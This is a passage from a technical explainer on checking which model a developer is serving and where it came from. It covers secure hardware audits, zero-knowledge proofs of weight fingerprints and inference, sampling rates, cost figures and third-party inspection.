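A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps even the machine's owner from reading it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a confidential model:

1. The hardware loads the agreed program and signs a digest of it with a key that nobody can extract from the chip.
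2. The developer checks the signature and encrypts the weights so that only this program can read them.
3. The program hashes the weights, runs the test and outputs a single result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the weights and the test, and a public log stores it.

A second secure environment links the result to the model in use. It loads the model for users, stops if the hash doesn't match, and signs each reply. Parts of this setup are already available commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in secure hardware under a public policy naming the approved model version.

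Schnabl and colleagues ran safety benchmarks rather than weight comparisons. Their prototype ran a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a 16-bit version on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU version's $0.12. They expect secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

Comparing weights should take much less computation because it generates no text. AWM, for example, takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer GPU. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, but the program can read and hash it one layer at a time, so most of the work would be loading the file.

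The examiner has to trust the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and the developer has to trust that nobody can extract the weights through a flaw in the hardware. The parties can repeat the test on chips from several vendors and choose which result to believe, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that this exposes the weights if any one of the systems is broken. Rival states may also struggle to find a vendor that both trust.

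### Proving a fingerprint in zero knowledge

HuRef uses two proofs so that others don't have to trust the developer. The first shows that the developer knows weights that match the commitment, that the last two layers of those weights give the invariant products, and that the published picture comes from those products. The second proves the value of the cosine similarity between the private model's products and those of an open model. Anyone can check either proof without seeing the private weights.

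Matrix products take relatively little computation to prove. To check that AB = C, a verifier can choose a random row vector r and compare (rA)B with rC. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, and the check requires multiplying only vectors by matrices. Proof systems use related methods on values that the verifier never sees.

HuRef's products for LLaMA 7B, with 4,096 tokens, take roughly 1.9 × 10¹² multiplications, about as many as running 290 tokens through the model. *Sable* (2026) compares how long different systems take to prove that a model produced an output. An older system, zkLLM, took 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token. Anthropic's FlashProve, on different hardware, took 0.56 per active parameter and token. At those rates, proving HuRef's products would take about a minute with zkLLM and about a second with FlashProve. These rough estimates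 leave out the commitment and the picture.

The commitment probably takes longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for models with up to 13 billion. If the time keeps growing in proportion to size, a 70-billion-parameter model would take between 2.4 and 2.8 hours on the same hardware, and a trillion-parameter model between 34 and 39 hours. The developer would have to make one commitment per version. That seems manageable, but Xu and Sheng describe their own zero-knowledge scheme as theoretical.

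Alignment adds a difficulty because a dishonest developer who supplies the neuron order can choose a bad one to lower the similarity score. The proof therefore has to show that no other order scores higher. For the assignment problem, the developer can prove this by giving each row i a number uᵢ and each column j a number vⱼ such that uᵢ + vⱼ ≥ Sᵢⱼ for every pair. No order can then score more than the sum of all these numbers. In the earlier three-neuron example, the row numbers 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 and the column numbers 0.1, 0 and 0 satisfy every condition. They add up to 2.35, which equals the score of the best matching, so no other matching scores higher. For a Llama 3 8B layer, the proof would have to cover about 206 million pairs. Invariants avoid this problem, so they are a better first choice.

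Exact scores can also leak the private weights. Suppose the private fingerprint is (3, 4). Its cosine similarity is 0.6 with (1, 0) and 0.8 with (0, 1), so these two comparisons reveal its direction. An examiner who could choose any comparison model could reconstruct a large fingerprint in the same way. The parties should therefore agree on a list of real models in advance and release only whether each score passes a threshold. They need the same precaution when using secure hardware or outside inspectors.

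### Checking that the committed weights are in use

A developer could commit to the weights of an independent model but serve one copied from another model. Zeng and colleagues propose that members of the public request proof that the model's replies came from the committed weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which produces such proofs, and suggests that they could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

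*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving a reply with FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt normally. The examiner needs proofs for only a random sample of replies, though. If 1% of replies came from another model, a sample of 299 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Proving those 299 would take as long as processing up to about 28,000 prompts. The examiner has to choose the sample after the developer has sent the replies, because otherwise the developer could use the committed model only for the sampled replies.

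Song objects that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, whereas real services use floating-point arithmetic. The two can diverge in long texts, and an honest developer then can't prove the reply. FlashProve-Next instead checks random parts of the computation that actually ran. For Qwen3 0.6B, one proof took 450 seconds on a GPU and was 8 MiB. Song has not yet proved that this faster version hides the weights. By default, the method accepts a reply even if just under half of its tokens break the committed sampling rule. Lowering this limit to a tenth means that proofs need about 6.6 times the resources.

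*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that checks only a random path of neurons from an output back to the input. It assumes that the commitment contains the correct weights. Such proofs link replies to a commitment but don't show where the committed weights came from, so the examiner also needs the fingerprint proof. Neither proof covers a model that the developer uses internally and never commits to.

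### Inspection by a third party

Xu and Sheng also consider an escrow agent that holds private fingerprints and compares them if a dispute arises. An inspector with the full weights can do more, such as trying a rotation after a signed permutation fails or looking more closely at one suspicious layer. With secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, the parties would have to program every such step in advance.

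The comparison takes no more work than it would for open models, but the inspector becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal the weights. Inspecting them on the developer's premises reduces this risk. There should also be a threshold for starting an inspection, since a rival could otherwise make a false accusation to gain access.

An inspector can also check which model is in use with less work than an outsider. Song notes that some existing methods verify a reply by rerunning it, which requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed used for sampling. Ordinary users don't have these, but a developer could give them to an inspector. Rerunning a random sample of replies would then reveal whether the developer was serving a different model from the one it showed the inspector.

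### The need for reference models

A comparison can detect descent only from models whose weights or fingerprints the examiner has. The fingerprints of modelDNA's 37 base models fit in a 57 MB archive that contains no full weights. The 37 include many of the best-known open families, but Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. A "no match" result means only that the tool found no match among the 37.

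Stolen closed models are harder to identify because outsiders can't recognise a disguised copy unless the owner has deposited a fingerprint of the original. The fingerprints of the original and the suspected copy have to use the same tokens, layers and normalisation, so developers would need to agree on a format before a dispute arises.

For an inspector counting training operations, the most important missing reference may be the developer's own earlier model. In the earlier example, the undeclared 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have gone into a model that nobody outside the company has seen. An agreement could require developers to commit to their weights at the end of every large run and to keep those weights. A later proof or a test in secure hardware could then compare the new model with each earlier one, using tokens chosen after both commitments. If the developer never declared the earlier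 run, there would be no commitment to compare with, and inspectors would have to find the run another way, such as through records of chip use.
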